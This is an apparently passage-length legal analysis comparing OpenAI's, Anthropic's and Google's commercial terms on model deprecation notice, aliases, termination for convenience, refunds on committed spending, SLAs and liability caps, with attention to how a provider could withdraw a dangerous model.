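Actual notice has often been longer than the minimum. In April 2026 OpenAI gave users of its computer-use preview three months' notice, and in November it gave users of GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview almost three months. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on June 9, 2026 and had not set a retirement date by December 3.

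The preview label is not a reliable sign of how risky a model is. In November 2026 Google made Gemini 4 Neon for cyber generally available, but only to customers it had approved for defensive security work, according to the latest entries in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Because the model is generally available, the 12-month promise covers it unless Google's special terms for such models provide otherwise. Conversely, when Google retired the Veo models on the Gemini API, the replacements it offered there were previews, so customers who stayed on that API had to accept a model with fewer promises.

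### Anthropic's terms have no modification clause

Anthropic's Commercial Terms have no general clause about changing or discontinuing its services. Anthropic doesn't need one to remove a model, because its standard terms don't promise to keep any model available. Anthropic permits the customer to "use the Services", and its definition of "Services" doesn't name any model.

Section L.2 supports this reading. Anthropic provides the services "as available" and disclaims any warranty that their use will be uninterrupted. These words make it difficult for a customer to argue that the contract contains an unwritten promise of continued access to a model, although they don't themselves give Anthropic a power to change anything.

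The customer's best document may be Anthropic's price page, because the terms incorporate it and it sets rates for models. The customer could argue that a listed model is part of what Anthropic agreed to sell. This argument seems weak, since a price list normally doesn't commit the seller to stocking a product for any length of time. The customer would have a stronger case if a negotiated contract named a model and a period. The case would also be stronger if Anthropic retired the model in bad faith, because Californian law implies a duty of good faith in every contract.

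Because Anthropic's terms have no clause on updates, its customers do not get the warnings and exit right that OpenAI's customers get, though they can end the agreement at any time. Anthropic also has less certainty that it may update a model. Google's and OpenAI's terms expressly allow updates, while Anthropic would have to argue that it never promised to keep a model unchanged. That argument should succeed under the standard terms.

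Anthropic's documentation page *Model deprecations* (December 3, 2026 copy) states that the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Section M.9 does not list that page among the documents that form the agreement, and it provides that the terms supersede "all other understandings" about the services. An arbitrator would therefore probably treat the 60 days as a statement of practice. A customer that had relied on the notice period to its detriment could try to enforce it outside the contract, but its prospects would be uncertain.

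### What the deprecation pages are worth

The table compares the notice that the three companies state with the notice they have recently given.

| | OpenAI, November 18, 2026 | Anthropic, December 3, 2026 | Google Cloud, 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated minimum | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | 12 months, but none for previews or where Google provides a materially similar replacement |
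| Recent notice | 6 months for GPT-5 and o3; 3 months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5; 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 days for Imagen 4; 30 days for preview image and video models |
| Exceptions | "Safety or compliance concerns" | None stated | Law, material security risk, economic or technical burden |
| Status | Probably a statement of practice | Statement of practice | Contractual promise |

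OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept to its own minimum notice period. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. Both appear to be ordinary generally available models, for which the stated minimum is six months, and OpenAI doesn't mention a safety or compliance reason.

OpenAI has also shortened the minimum notice period for image generation models. In August 2026, the three-month minimum applied only to specialised variants, such as coding models. By November 18, it also covered image generation models. OpenAI had given its older image models almost six months' notice in June, but on November 10 it gave GPT Image 2 three months. That model dates from April 2026, so it will have lasted less than ten months.

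OpenAI also changed its wording on safety. In the August copy of *Deprecations*, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" if a safety or compliance concern forced an early retirement. The November copy keeps the exception but omits that promise, so the current page contains no commitment to any notice in such a case.

A customer could still argue that the notice periods are binding. OpenAI warrants that its services match the documentation, including any documentation that it "makes publicly available", and the deprecations page is on its developer documentation site. If OpenAI retires a model after three months when it promised six on that page, the customer could say that the service no longer conforms to the documentation.

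The argument has two weaknesses. The warranty concerns the services, and a notice period describes OpenAI's behaviour more than how a service works. OpenAI can also edit the page at any time. Even if the argument succeeded, the page's own exception would cover a withdrawal on safety grounds, so a binding page would do OpenAI little harm in that case.

A binding page would be a bigger problem for Anthropic because its page has no safety exception. Anthropic could not use the page to justify switching off a dangerous model overnight. Every retirement date it has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, close to the 60 days it promises, whereas it gave users of Claude Opus 3 more than six months in 2025.

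Changes to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page suggest that the company doesn't regard it as a contract. An older copy had a column headed "Guaranteed Available Until", and the current one has "Tentative retirement date". On November 17, 2026, Anthropic still assured affected customers on the page that it would always email them. By December 3, it had limited its emails to customers using the model on the Claude API and advised customers on cloud platforms to check their retirement dates themselves, since some platforms set their own schedules.

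Google's promise is the only one of the three that is clearly in the contract, but customers can't easily work out a retirement date from it. A customer found, in the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, that Google listed October 20, 2026 for that model on its enterprise platform but gave no shutdown date on the Gemini API. In April, Google had set the enterprise date at October 16. Postponements help customers who need more time, but they make planning harder.

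Some customers may be able to keep using a model long after it is retired for everyone else. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests "through the standard API", and it tells developers that they may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity for continued access. Continued access is harmless if the model is merely old, but in an emergency withdrawal OpenAI would also have to end these arrangements, which may have negotiated terms.

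OpenAI lets some customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, and when it retires the original model it shuts down the fine-tuned versions too. If the retailer had trained its support desk's model on thousands of past conversations, it would have to start again with another model. OpenAI also began to close self-service fine-tuning on May 7, 2026. Organisations that had never used it lost the option that day, while active users can create new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

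### Dated versions and moving names

A customer can lose a model without any request failing, depending on which name its software uses. Providers often give a model a dated name for one fixed version and a shorter name, or alias, for that version. For instance, OpenAI lists GPT-5 both as "gpt-5" and under a name that includes the date August 7, 2025.

Some aliases switch to a new model automatically. According to the May 2026 copy of Google Cloud's lifecycle page, the auto-updated alias of a Gemini model "always points to the latest stable model", so it changes when Google releases a new one. After a switch, the retailer's software would send the same request as the day before and get an answer from a different model. Customers can't always tell from the name whether they are using an alias or a fixed version. The fixed version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had "001" at the end of its name, but the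 alias and the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same name.

Anthropic's undated names work differently, at least at retirement. The name "claude-opus-4-5" refers to the same model as the dated name, and requests using either name will return an error once the model retires on January 22, 2027. An error is more disruptive than a silent switch, but the retailer would know that something had changed.

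Moving an alias to a newer model is a modification under the contract. OpenAI has to email its customers only if the change materially reduces functionality, which a newer model seldom does. Google's 12-month promise doesn't help much either, since the alias still works and the replacement is usually similar. Customers who want a fixed model can use a dated version where one exists, but they then have to watch for its retirement.

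An alias also makes it easy to withdraw a dangerous model. The provider could point the name at an older, safer model within minutes, and support desks that used the alias would keep working. Customers on dated versions are harder to move. If the provider redirected their requests too, they would have a stronger complaint than alias users, because the documentation had told them which model the name meant. But most of them would probably prefer a substitute model to an error.

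Google has begun to redirect requests for some older models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records a December 1, 2026 announcement of deprecations and "automatic routing" for Gemini 2.5 models and a model called Argon. Existing integrations may continue to work, though developers should check their settings. So it is already technically possible to replace a model while customers are using it, at least for routine retirements.

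Providers can also change an API without changing the model. Anthropic removed three settings from the API version dated October 21, 2026, including "temperature", which controls how varied a model's answers are. Software that sends one of them to that version gets an error. Customers on earlier API versions can keep using the settings with older models, so a dated API version protects them in somewhat the same way as a dated model name. Anthropic hasn't promised in its contract to keep the earlier versions, whereas Google would have to give 12 months' notice of a significant change that broke customers' code.

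### Changing the terms instead

These changes all alter the service but not the contract, which usually takes longer to change. OpenAI and Anthropic normally need 30 days for a material update, as described above, and Google Cloud has a similar period in section 1.4(b). Google can shorten it, because the 30 days apply "unless otherwise noted by Google". Updates that apply to new functionality or are required by law take effect immediately. Section 1.4(c) sets nearly the same rules for the documents the agreement links to.

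Google's material changes to the agreement apply to customers of Looker and its security operations products only when their order terms renew. Customers who buy AI models through Google Cloud's main platform don't have this protection.

That weakens the 12-month promise. The contract seems to let Google post an amendment deleting section 1.4(e), wait 30 days and then discontinue a model without further notice. For customers on standard terms, continuing to use the service would count as agreement. Google is unlikely to do this, because the clause protects customers of the whole cloud platform and many of them would object.

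A customer who dislikes new terms can leave Google or Anthropic, subject to any spending commitment. OpenAI's equivalent right is more limited. Section 16.13 allows a customer who disagrees with an update to stop using the services or "terminate this Agreement under Section 11", but Section 11 lets the customer terminate only if OpenAI becomes insolvent, ceases business or fails to fix a material breach. This makes it harder for OpenAI's customers to leave over worse terms than over worse service. The restriction mostly affects customers who bought online, since signed order forms are exempt from most updates.

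Price changes follow separate rules. Changes to OpenAI's published prices can take effect 14 days after it posts them. Anthropic's can take effect on "the earlier of" 30 days after posting or the customer's receipt of notice, which could mean that an email makes a price rise effective immediately. A very high price would drive most customers away from a model, but it would be a poor way to deal with a dangerous model because customers willing to pay could keep using it.

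A provider that wants a clear right to withdraw future models could include it in the terms on which it releases them. Google's updates to its terms for new functionality take effect immediately. OpenAI's updates for a newly launched service or feature bind customers, even those with a signed order form, when they first use that service or feature. Anthropic could post its new terms 30 days before a launch. Google already sets special conditions for one class of model, Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, in section 31 of its service-specific terms. This approach would not cover models that customers already use under the old terms.

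## Ending a customer's contract, refunds and committed spending

Unlike retiring a model, termination ends the whole contract. It also determines who owes money to whom, which matters a great deal to a customer that has committed to years of spending.

The table compares the main rights to end a contract when neither side has done anything wrong. It uses OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's terms as of November 23, 2026 and the 2025 version of Google Cloud's terms.

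| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider wants to leave, no reason given | No right to | 30 days' notice (I.2) | 30 days' notice (8.4) |
| Customer wants to leave, no reason given | No right to | Any time, on notice | Any time, on notice |
| Product is likely to infringe someone's rights | License, replace or modify it, otherwise terminate (13.3) | No special procedure | License, replace or modify it, otherwise withdraw it (13.5) |

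### Termination for convenience

Anthropic can end a contract without giving a reason if it gives 30 days' notice, and Google has the same right. Both can do this even if the customer has followed every rule. Customers can leave on the same basis, and Google Cloud's August 2020 terms already gave them this right.

OpenAI has no such right. Under section 11.2, it can end the agreement only if the customer doesn't fix a material breach within 30 days of written notice, becomes insolvent or stops doing business. The customer has the same grounds against OpenAI. OpenAI can also terminate the services for late payment without waiting 30 days.

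The lack of a right to terminate for convenience matters most when a contract promises a particular model. Suppose the retailer has negotiated an order form that guarantees its model for two years, and after ten months the provider decides that the model is too dangerous to run. A provider with this right could give notice and end its obligation a month later. OpenAI lacks that right, so it would owe the retailer the model for another fourteen months. If it switched the model off anyway, it would be in breach for the rest of the term.

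Customers on standard terms usually have no such promise, so a provider can retire the model without ending the contract. Termination would be a poor way to deal with an emergency even for Anthropic, because it takes 30 days and also cuts the customer off from every other Claude model. Anthropic could retire the dangerous model immediately and let the contract run out, but then the only effect of the termination would be to lose a customer.

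Ending thousands of contracts at once also poses a practical problem, because under section M.1 of Anthropic's terms, a notice takes effect only when the customer receives it. The 30 days therefore run separately for each customer, and might never start if the notice is emailed to an abandoned address. Section 16.5 of OpenAI's terms avoids this problem by treating a notice as given when OpenAI sends it to the customer's account email address.

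Anthropic can end access faster under its terms for teachers and schools, which let it do so at any time "at its sole discretion if we believe there is misuse". It doesn't need to wait or to show that its belief is reasonable. But it must believe there is misuse, so it couldn't use this right to withdraw a model only because the model was dangerous.

### Fixed terms and signed order forms

OpenAI can presumably still end a customer's contract by declining to renew it, because section 1.2 of the Services Agreement doesn't limit non-renewal to customers. The agreement lasts for the term on the order form, and the section requires notice of non-renewal at least 30 days before the next term begins.

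How long OpenAI has to wait depends on when it discovers a problem. If the retailer's one-year contract renews automatically every January 1, OpenAI has to give notice by December 2 to prevent the renewal. If it discovers a problem on December 10, the contract renews for another full year, because a renewal without a new order form lasts as long as the previous term. A longer contract could bind OpenAI for much longer. ServiceNow's, for example, runs for three years, though its private terms may give OpenAI rights that the standard contract doesn't.

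It is less clear how OpenAI would end the contract of a developer who pays for API usage and never agreed to a fixed term. California courts have often let either side end an open-ended contract on reasonable notice, and OpenAI could argue that this rule covers the developer's contract. The developer would reply that section 11.2 lists the grounds for termination and doesn't include convenience. OpenAI's argument seems better to me, because otherwise the contract would last until one side breached it.

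OpenAI could add a right to terminate for convenience to its standard agreement. After 30 days, the new right would bind customers who had bought online, but section 16.13.b exempts signed order forms. A company that signed a three-year form in June 2026 could hold OpenAI to the old termination grounds until June 2029, except for any services launched after it signed.

Signed order forms also rank higher in OpenAI's terms than they once did. An enterprise agreement for federal buyers, online in December 2024, ranked OpenAI's policies above the order form. The Services Agreement puts the order form first.

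Anthropic's Commercial Terms do not exempt signed orders, but a customer with a separately negotiated contract would follow that contract's amendment rules.

### What a customer owes when its model is gone

Section 6.1 of OpenAI's agreement makes fees non-refundable and minimum commitments non-cancellable, both "except as required by law or as otherwise specifically permitted in the Agreement". ConductAtlas's August 2026 capture of the current agreement still contains the sentence on refunds.

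Section 11.3 adds that any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due immediately when the agreement ends, "except for a termination by Customer for cause". The rule is sensible when a customer breaks the contract to escape its commitment, but it works badly when the customer leaves because of something OpenAI did.

Suppose the retailer has committed to spend $1.2 million over two years and pays $50,000 a month. After ten months, $700,000 remains unpaid. On a literal reading, the result depends on how the contract ends:

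| What happens | The unpaid $700,000 | Prepaid fees for unused services |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer stays and uses other models | Due over the next 14 months | Retailer can still use them |
| Retailer leaves under section 2.3 after a material loss of functionality | Due immediately | No refund promised |
| Retailer terminates because OpenAI failed to fix a material breach | Not due | No refund promised |
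| OpenAI terminates under section 13.3 because the product may infringe | Due immediately | OpenAI refunds them |

On this reading, using the right to leave under section 2.3 would make the retailer worse off. It would pay $700,000 either way, but if it left, it would pay sooner and get nothing in return.

The retailer could argue that it had terminated "for cause" because OpenAI had made the service worse. The agreement doesn't define "for cause", but the phrase normally refers to a breach or insolvency, and an update that section 2.3 allows isn't a breach. The retailer could also argue that section 2.3 "specifically" permits it to cancel the commitment. OpenAI would answer that the section permits the customer to end the agreement, and that section 11.3 determines what the customer then owes.

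OpenAI lets customers terminate when an update materially reduces functionality. The retailer's best argument is that this right would serve no purpose if leaving cost more than staying, because nobody would use it. An arbitrator might well accept that, but a customer with a large commitment would take a serious risk by leaving before the point was settled.

The retailer would be in a much stronger position if its order form promised the model. Removing the model would then probably be a material breach. OpenAI would have 30 days to fix the breach, and it couldn't safely do that by restoring a dangerous model. If it didn't fix the breach in time, the retailer could terminate for cause. Section 11.3 would then only prevent the unpaid commitment from becoming due immediately, but the order form ends with the agreement, so there would be no later date on which to pay it.

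Most commitments are probably less specific. If the retailer promised to spend $1.2 million on OpenAI's API in general, it still owes the money after its model becomes unavailable, but can spend it on another model. That is tolerable for a support desk but would be much worse for a business that committed to the API only to make videos with Sora. That business might try to rescind the contract under California law, which allows this if a material part of what a party was due to receive fails. OpenAI would reply that it sold access to a range of services, most of which still work.

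Under its terms of January 1, 2026, OpenAI doesn't refund prepaid service credits unless the law requires it, and the credits normally expire a year after purchase. If OpenAI retired a developer's preferred model, the developer would have to use any remaining credits on other models before they expired.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms don't mention refunds on termination. Under Section I.4, termination ends the customer's access but leaves the fees section in force. Separate terms cover prepaid credits. If Anthropic ended a contract for convenience, the main terms would give the customer no express right to recover an unused balance. Anthropic would find it hard to defend keeping the money, so a refund seems likely in practice.

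### The withdrawal procedure for infringing products

OpenAI does have a procedure for withdrawing a product because of a defect in the product itself, but the defect has to be an infringement of intellectual property, such as a copyright or patent. Section 13.3 of the Services Agreement applies when OpenAI reasonably believes that any part of its services is likely to become the subject of an infringement claim. OpenAI doesn't have to wait for anyone to sue. It then has to try one of two solutions before it can withdraw anything:

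- It can obtain the right for the customer to continue using the service, at its own expense. For example, it might pay a copyright owner for a licence.
- It can replace or modify the service.

If neither is commercially practicable, OpenAI may terminate the agreement by written notice and must refund any prepaid amounts for unused services. The section sets no notice period. Customers must promptly follow OpenAI's reasonable instructions, including an instruction to stop using the service.

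None of this depends on the customer's conduct. If OpenAI believed that a model was likely to infringe, it could send every customer who used the model the same notice on the same day. Customers who had done nothing wrong would lose the product, but they would get a partial refund.

Google's section 13.5 follows the same sequence, but its last step is better targeted. Google can suspend or terminate the customer's use of the affected services, whereas OpenAI's last step terminates the whole agreement. If a single image model infringed someone's copyright and OpenAI relied on section 13.3, it would have to end the retailer's access to text models too. OpenAI would presumably retire the image model under section 2.3 instead.

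The refund in section 13.3 conflicts with other parts of OpenAI's terms. Read literally, section 11.3 would let OpenAI withdraw an infringing product, refund the retailer's last prepayment and then bill it for the remaining $700,000. This looks like a drafting oversight, and an arbitrator would be unlikely to enforce it. Section 13.3 also conflicts, less seriously, with the credit terms, which make prepaid credits non-refundable unless the law requires otherwise. The specific promise in section 13.3 should prevail there, although OpenAI's order of precedence doesn't list the credit terms.

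A provider could adapt this procedure to safety with very little redrafting. If it reasonably believed a model was likely to cause serious harm, it would first try to fix or replace the model, and if that failed, withdraw it and refund unused fees. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google terms compared here contains such a clause.

OpenAI has less financial reason to reserve a right to withdraw a dangerous product than an infringing one, which may explain the difference. It promises to cover its customers' costs if a third party sues them because OpenAI's services infringe, so withdrawing an infringing product limits what OpenAI has to pay. It makes no similar promise about other harm that a model causes, and section 13.2 requires the customer to cover third-party claims against OpenAI that relate to the customer's application.

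This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also covers its customers against infringement claims but has no withdrawal procedure. It may not need one, because it can terminate for convenience and its standard terms don't promise any particular model.

OpenAI couldn't easily use section 13.3 as a substitute for a safety clause. Even if a dangerous model was also the subject of a copyright claim, OpenAI would have to conclude that a licence, a replacement and a modification were all impracticable. If its real reason for using the section was safety, a customer could accuse it of acting in bad faith.

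OpenAI has reserved broader powers over some products that its customers build. Its service terms of November 13, 2026 allow it to remove a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, "at any time for any reason without notice", and list security as one example of a reason. OpenAI could have written an equally broad clause for its own models, but customers who build businesses on those models would have been much more likely to object.

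### Software on the customer's own machines

Software installed on a customer's own machines may keep running after the contract ends, so Section 10 of OpenAI's service terms requires the customer to permanently delete it and all copies on termination.

OpenAI can end the software licence immediately by written notice, without needing a reason, so it can recall installed software much more freely than it can end the agreement. The limits in section 11.2 probably wouldn't prevent this, because the service terms take precedence over the main agreement.

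Enforcement is weaker, because Section 10 doesn't require customers to confirm that they have deleted anything or to let OpenAI check. If an open-source licence gives the customer greater rights over part of the software, those rights prevail for that part, and the customer may be able to keep it.

These gaps probably matter little for a frontier model at present. Customers may use the software only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them, so a connecting tool is useless once OpenAI stops running the model. They would matter much more if OpenAI supplied a model inside an installed package, since an old copy could keep running.

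### What larger customers negotiate

The version of the Services Agreement for U.S. federal buyers, dated April 30, 2026, differs most from the standard text in its payment terms. OpenAI removed the sentence that makes unpaid commitments due on termination and the general statement that fees are non-refundable. With these changes and the pro rata refund for discontinued services, an agency whose model was discontinued could recover its unused fees and wouldn't immediately owe the rest of its commitment. The agency can also cancel a commitment where federal purchasing rules allow it, and its contract doesn't renew automatically without its consent.

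OpenAI gave up its ordinary termination right as well. The federal version of section 11.2 sends disputes through the government's procedure, and OpenAI must "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is over. If an agency formally objected to the loss of a model, OpenAI might have to keep serving that model for months. OpenAI would then have to rely on its right to suspend access in a Security Emergency, which is limited by the definition of that term.

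It did keep the infringement procedure, including OpenAI's right to terminate and refund, though an addendum makes any termination by OpenAI subject to the disputes procedure. The buyer had removed most of OpenAI's other rights to end the contract, but still accepted that OpenAI might have to withdraw a defective product. A safety clause that followed a similar procedure might therefore be easier to negotiate than a general right to terminate.

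The data processing addendum attached to the federal version also allows termination when neither side is at fault. If a customer objects to a new subcontractor that would handle its data and the two sides can't resolve the objection, either may terminate the affected services, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees for the period after termination. OpenAI evidently accepts no-fault termination with a refund when the problem is narrow and easy to define.

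The December 2024 agreement for federal buyers was more useful for safety because it allowed OpenAI to terminate the agreement, or any single order, to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to anyone. The government's disputes procedure still applied, and OpenAI first had to make reasonable efforts to give the customer a chance to resolve the issue. The agreement didn't promise a refund if OpenAI terminated for this reason. By April 2026, OpenAI had improved the refund terms but could no longer terminate over a risk of harm.

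These federal texts are imperfect evidence of what a bank or a retailer could negotiate. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2026 version that it changed some terms because they were inconsistent with procurement law, and a private customer couldn't make that argument.

Anthropic earned roughly 80% of its $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 from enterprise customers who pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which covers the company's filing for its stock market listing. Many contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

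At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that this figure combines deferred revenue, which is money received for services not yet delivered, with non-cancelable amounts not yet recorded as revenue. The total equals about four months of revenue at the first-half rate, so most of Anthropic's expected sales were not yet under firm commitment.

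Ending contracts, then, would probably cost Anthropic more in lost sales than in refunds. It would also still have its own bills to pay. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for however little its customers use. Its directors have some legal freedom to accept such a loss. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

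Anthropic has been trying to make its income more predictable by offering enterprise customers lower prices for non-cancelable, multi-year deals with minimum spending, as Kahn also reports. A customer that gives up its right to leave has good reason to ask Anthropic to do the same, or at least to promise a refund if a model becomes unavailable. If Anthropic agreed to the first request, it would lose its 30-day exit from some of its largest contracts.

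## Service-level commitments and liability caps

When a model becomes unavailable, the fee for the missing service is often the smallest part of a customer's loss. A company that has built a product on the model also loses sales until the model returns or the company finds a substitute. How much it can recover depends on any service-level agreement (SLA) in its plan and on the clauses that limit the provider's liability for breach of contract.

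### Plans with and without an SLA

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises any level of availability in its standard terms. OpenAI provides its services "as is" under section 12.2 of the May 2025 Services Agreement, apart from one warranty, and Anthropic disclaims any warranty of uninterrupted use.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate a commitment. *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*, by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates with software vendors for buyers, describes a financial services firm that lost an AI service for four hours and had no SLA. The consultancy then obtained an amendment with a 99.9% uptime commitment and credits worth 30 days of fees for any future breach. Redress sells this kind of help, so it has presumably picked a flattering example. By comparison, a four-hour outage would earn a credit of only 10% of the month's bill under Google's and Amazon's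 published schedules.

OpenAI also sells an uptime commitment through *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which lets enterprise customers buy units of processing capacity in advance with a 99.9% uptime SLA. Each unit gives access to "one specific model snapshot" for at least 30 days. A unit of GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day, so the smallest GPT-5.5 purchase is $22,500. The price list doesn't include a credit schedule, define downtime or list exclusions, so the customer's remedy if OpenAI misses the uptime target depends on the terms it signs.

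The snapshot may matter more to the customer than the SLA. If an order form names a snapshot and a 30-day term, those terms would prevail over OpenAI's general right to update its services. Few of OpenAI's public plans come as close to guaranteeing a particular model. The commitment would last only the 30-day minimum, though, unless the customer had bought its units for longer.

Anthropic has a comparable Priority Tier, and its 2025 documentation gave a target of 99.5% uptime. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) also describes uptime for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a target, on a tier that offers reserved capacity for one or three months. If a provider states no remedy for missing a target, the customer has little to enforce.

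### How the published SLAs work

The cloud companies publish fuller terms. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified June 30, 2026, covers Gemini models on the platform formerly called Vertex AI. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*, dated October 4, 2023, covers Amazon's platform for Claude and other models. For Azure, Microsoft's SLA dated December 1, 2025 sets general rules, and Redress Compliance's *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans* (2026) gives the availability figures for OpenAI's models.

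| | Gemini on Google Cloud | OpenAI models on Azure | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised availability | 99.5%, or 95% for models that Google designates for "shorter availability" | 99.9% | 99.9% in each region |
| Downtime | Five or more consecutive minutes in which over 5% of valid requests return a server error | Time when the service doesn't answer | Share of requests that return a 500 error, averaged over five-minute intervals |
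| Credit | 10% below 99.5%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, possibly 100% below 95% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% |
| Ceiling on credits | 50% of the month's bill for the service | The month's fees for the service | The month's Bedrock charges in the region |
| Suspended customers | No credit for errors caused by a breach of the agreement | No credit in several cases of customer fault | No credit |
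| Retired models | Probably no credit | No credit outside the model's support window | No credit |
| Previews | No credit, unless the documentation provides otherwise | No credit | No specific rule |

The maximum service credit on Azure is uncertain. The Redress guide, updated in October 2026, puts it at 25%, while another page by Redress Compliance also lists a 100% credit for availability below 95%. The guide also overstates the time Microsoft's own text allows for claims, and it advises buyers to ask for a credit for slow responses even though Microsoft already offers one of 10%.

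Customers get service credits only when uptime falls below a set level. In a 30-day month, that takes about 43 minutes of downtime if the level is 99.9%, 3.6 hours if it is 99.5% and 36 hours if it is 95%. The credits then rise in steps, so customers can get the same amount for a short outage as for a long one. Redress Compliance calculates that an Azure customer with a monthly bill of $180,000 would get $18,000 for either a 95-minute outage or a six-hour one.

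A service credit is normally a discount on future bills, so it is of little use to a customer that wants to leave. It is different from the prepaid "Service Credits" that OpenAI sells.

Customers have to claim their credits. Google requires notice within 30 days, along with log files that show the downtime. Microsoft must receive an Azure claim within 60 days of the incident. Amazon allows until the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. It asks for the date, time and availability of each affected five-minute interval, and for the words "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line.

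Some ordinary uses fall outside the SLAs. Google excludes requests that use its "Grounding with Google Search" feature, so if the retailer's support desk looked up answers that way, its failed requests wouldn't count. But a preview component inside a generally available service doesn't cancel Google's unrelated commitments for that service, as Google Cloud clarified in its service-specific terms on May 29, 2026.

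### Why a withdrawn model might not count as downtime

Google counts only error codes in the 500s against availability, which mean that the server failed, and Amazon counts only "a 500 error code". A request for a retired model normally gets a code in the 400s, which means that something was wrong with the request, for instance that it asked for something that doesn't exist. A provider could therefore remove a model from every customer and still record 100% availability.

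The response code may depend on how engineers remove the model. If they switched off the servers abruptly and requests returned server errors, Google Cloud customers could argue that the withdrawal was downtime. Google could reply that only "Valid Requests" count, which must be ones that "would normally result in a non-error response". That reply is convincing once Google has removed the model from its documentation, but less so in the first hours, when customers are still following the unchanged instructions.

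Amazon's SLA for Bedrock measures availability only for "models that are available on Amazon Bedrock" and excludes unavailability caused by Amazon suspending or terminating a customer's right to use the service. It also treats any interval in which the customer sent no requests as 100% available. A customer that moved all its traffic to another provider on the first day of an ordinary outage would therefore raise Amazon's measured availability, and could lose its credit by not continuing to send some requests to Bedrock.

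Two of Microsoft's exclusions from service credits could matter when it withdraws a model. One covers features used outside their "Support Windows", the periods in which Microsoft supports them, so customers get no credit for a retired model. The other covers problems caused by using a service after Microsoft has advised the customer to use it differently. If Microsoft emailed customers telling them to switch models, those that didn't would probably have no claim after that.

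Latency commitments don't cover a model that stops answering requests altogether, either. Google's commitment applies to three Gemini 2.5 models on reserved capacity and measures only successful requests. Azure counts a minute with no successful requests as a minute without excessive delay.

Redress Compliance advises buyers to use their bargaining power to get a minimum notice period before a provider retires a model, rather than a higher uptime percentage. That seems right for a customer worried about losing a model, because raising the uptime commitment from 99.9% to 99.99% doesn't help if the SLA doesn't count the withdrawal as downtime.

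The SLAs also differ in which other remedies they exclude. Google's credit is the "sole and exclusive remedy" for failing to meet the availability target. If withdrawing a model isn't a failure of that kind, the customer can still sue for breach of another clause, such as the promise of 12 months' notice. Microsoft's exclusion covers "any performance or availability issues", and Amazon's covers any "failure by us to provide Amazon Bedrock", unless the customer's main agreement provides otherwise. An Amazon customer whose model is withdrawn could therefore be limited to a credit it doesn't qualify for.

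### Warranties

Outside the SLAs, only OpenAI among the three developers warrants how its services perform. In section 12.1, it promises that they will match the documentation. If the documentation lists a model as available and every request for it fails, the customer can argue that the services don't conform. The agreement sets no special remedy for this, so the customer would claim ordinary damages, subject to the liability limits.

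Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to enter the agreement and that doing so doesn't violate its corporate rules. Google warrants its authority and its compliance with the law, but disclaims any warranty that use will be error-free or uninterrupted. Its customers can rely instead on section 1.1, where Google Cloud promises to provide the services in accordance with the agreement, including the SLAs.

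### Liability caps and their exceptions

All three developers exclude some kinds of loss and cap liability for the rest at about twelve months' payments. The table uses OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's terms as of November 23, 2026 and Google Cloud's terms of July 1, 2025. Google Cloud lists one later change to section 12, which extended the cap to Google Workspace in October 2025. In the table, an indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if a third party sues it.

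| | OpenAI, section 14 | Anthropic, section L.3 | Google Cloud, section 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded losses | Indirect, consequential and similar damages, "including lost profits" | Indirect, consequential and similar damages, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, and the cost of substitute services | Indirect, consequential and similar damages; also lost revenues, profits, savings or goodwill |
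| Cap | Everything the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event | Fees paid for the services in "the previous 12 months" | Fees paid for the relevant group of services in the 12 months before the event; $5,000 for free services |
| Exceptions to the exclusion | Gross negligence or willful misconduct; customer's breach of the use restrictions; OpenAI's breach of its security commitments; breach of confidentiality | Indemnities | Fraud; indemnities; infringing the other party's intellectual property; payment obligations; liability that the law doesn't allow a party to limit |
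| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence or willful misconduct; indemnities; customer's payment obligations | Indemnities | Same as for the exclusion |

Most of these exceptions don't cover losing access to a model. The indemnities cover third-party claims, mainly over intellectual property, not a customer's own lost sales. OpenAI's exception for security commitments would help a customer whose data leaked, but only partly, because it lifts the exclusion of lost profits and leaves the cap in place.

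Lawyers distinguish direct losses, which follow naturally from a breach, from consequential ones, which depend on the customer's particular circumstances. The value of ten days of undelivered service is a direct loss, while profits the customer would have made from its own customers are usually consequential. OpenAI excludes consequential damages "including lost profits", so a customer could argue that its lost profits were a direct loss and therefore not excluded. That argument won't work against Google, which excludes lost profits separately.

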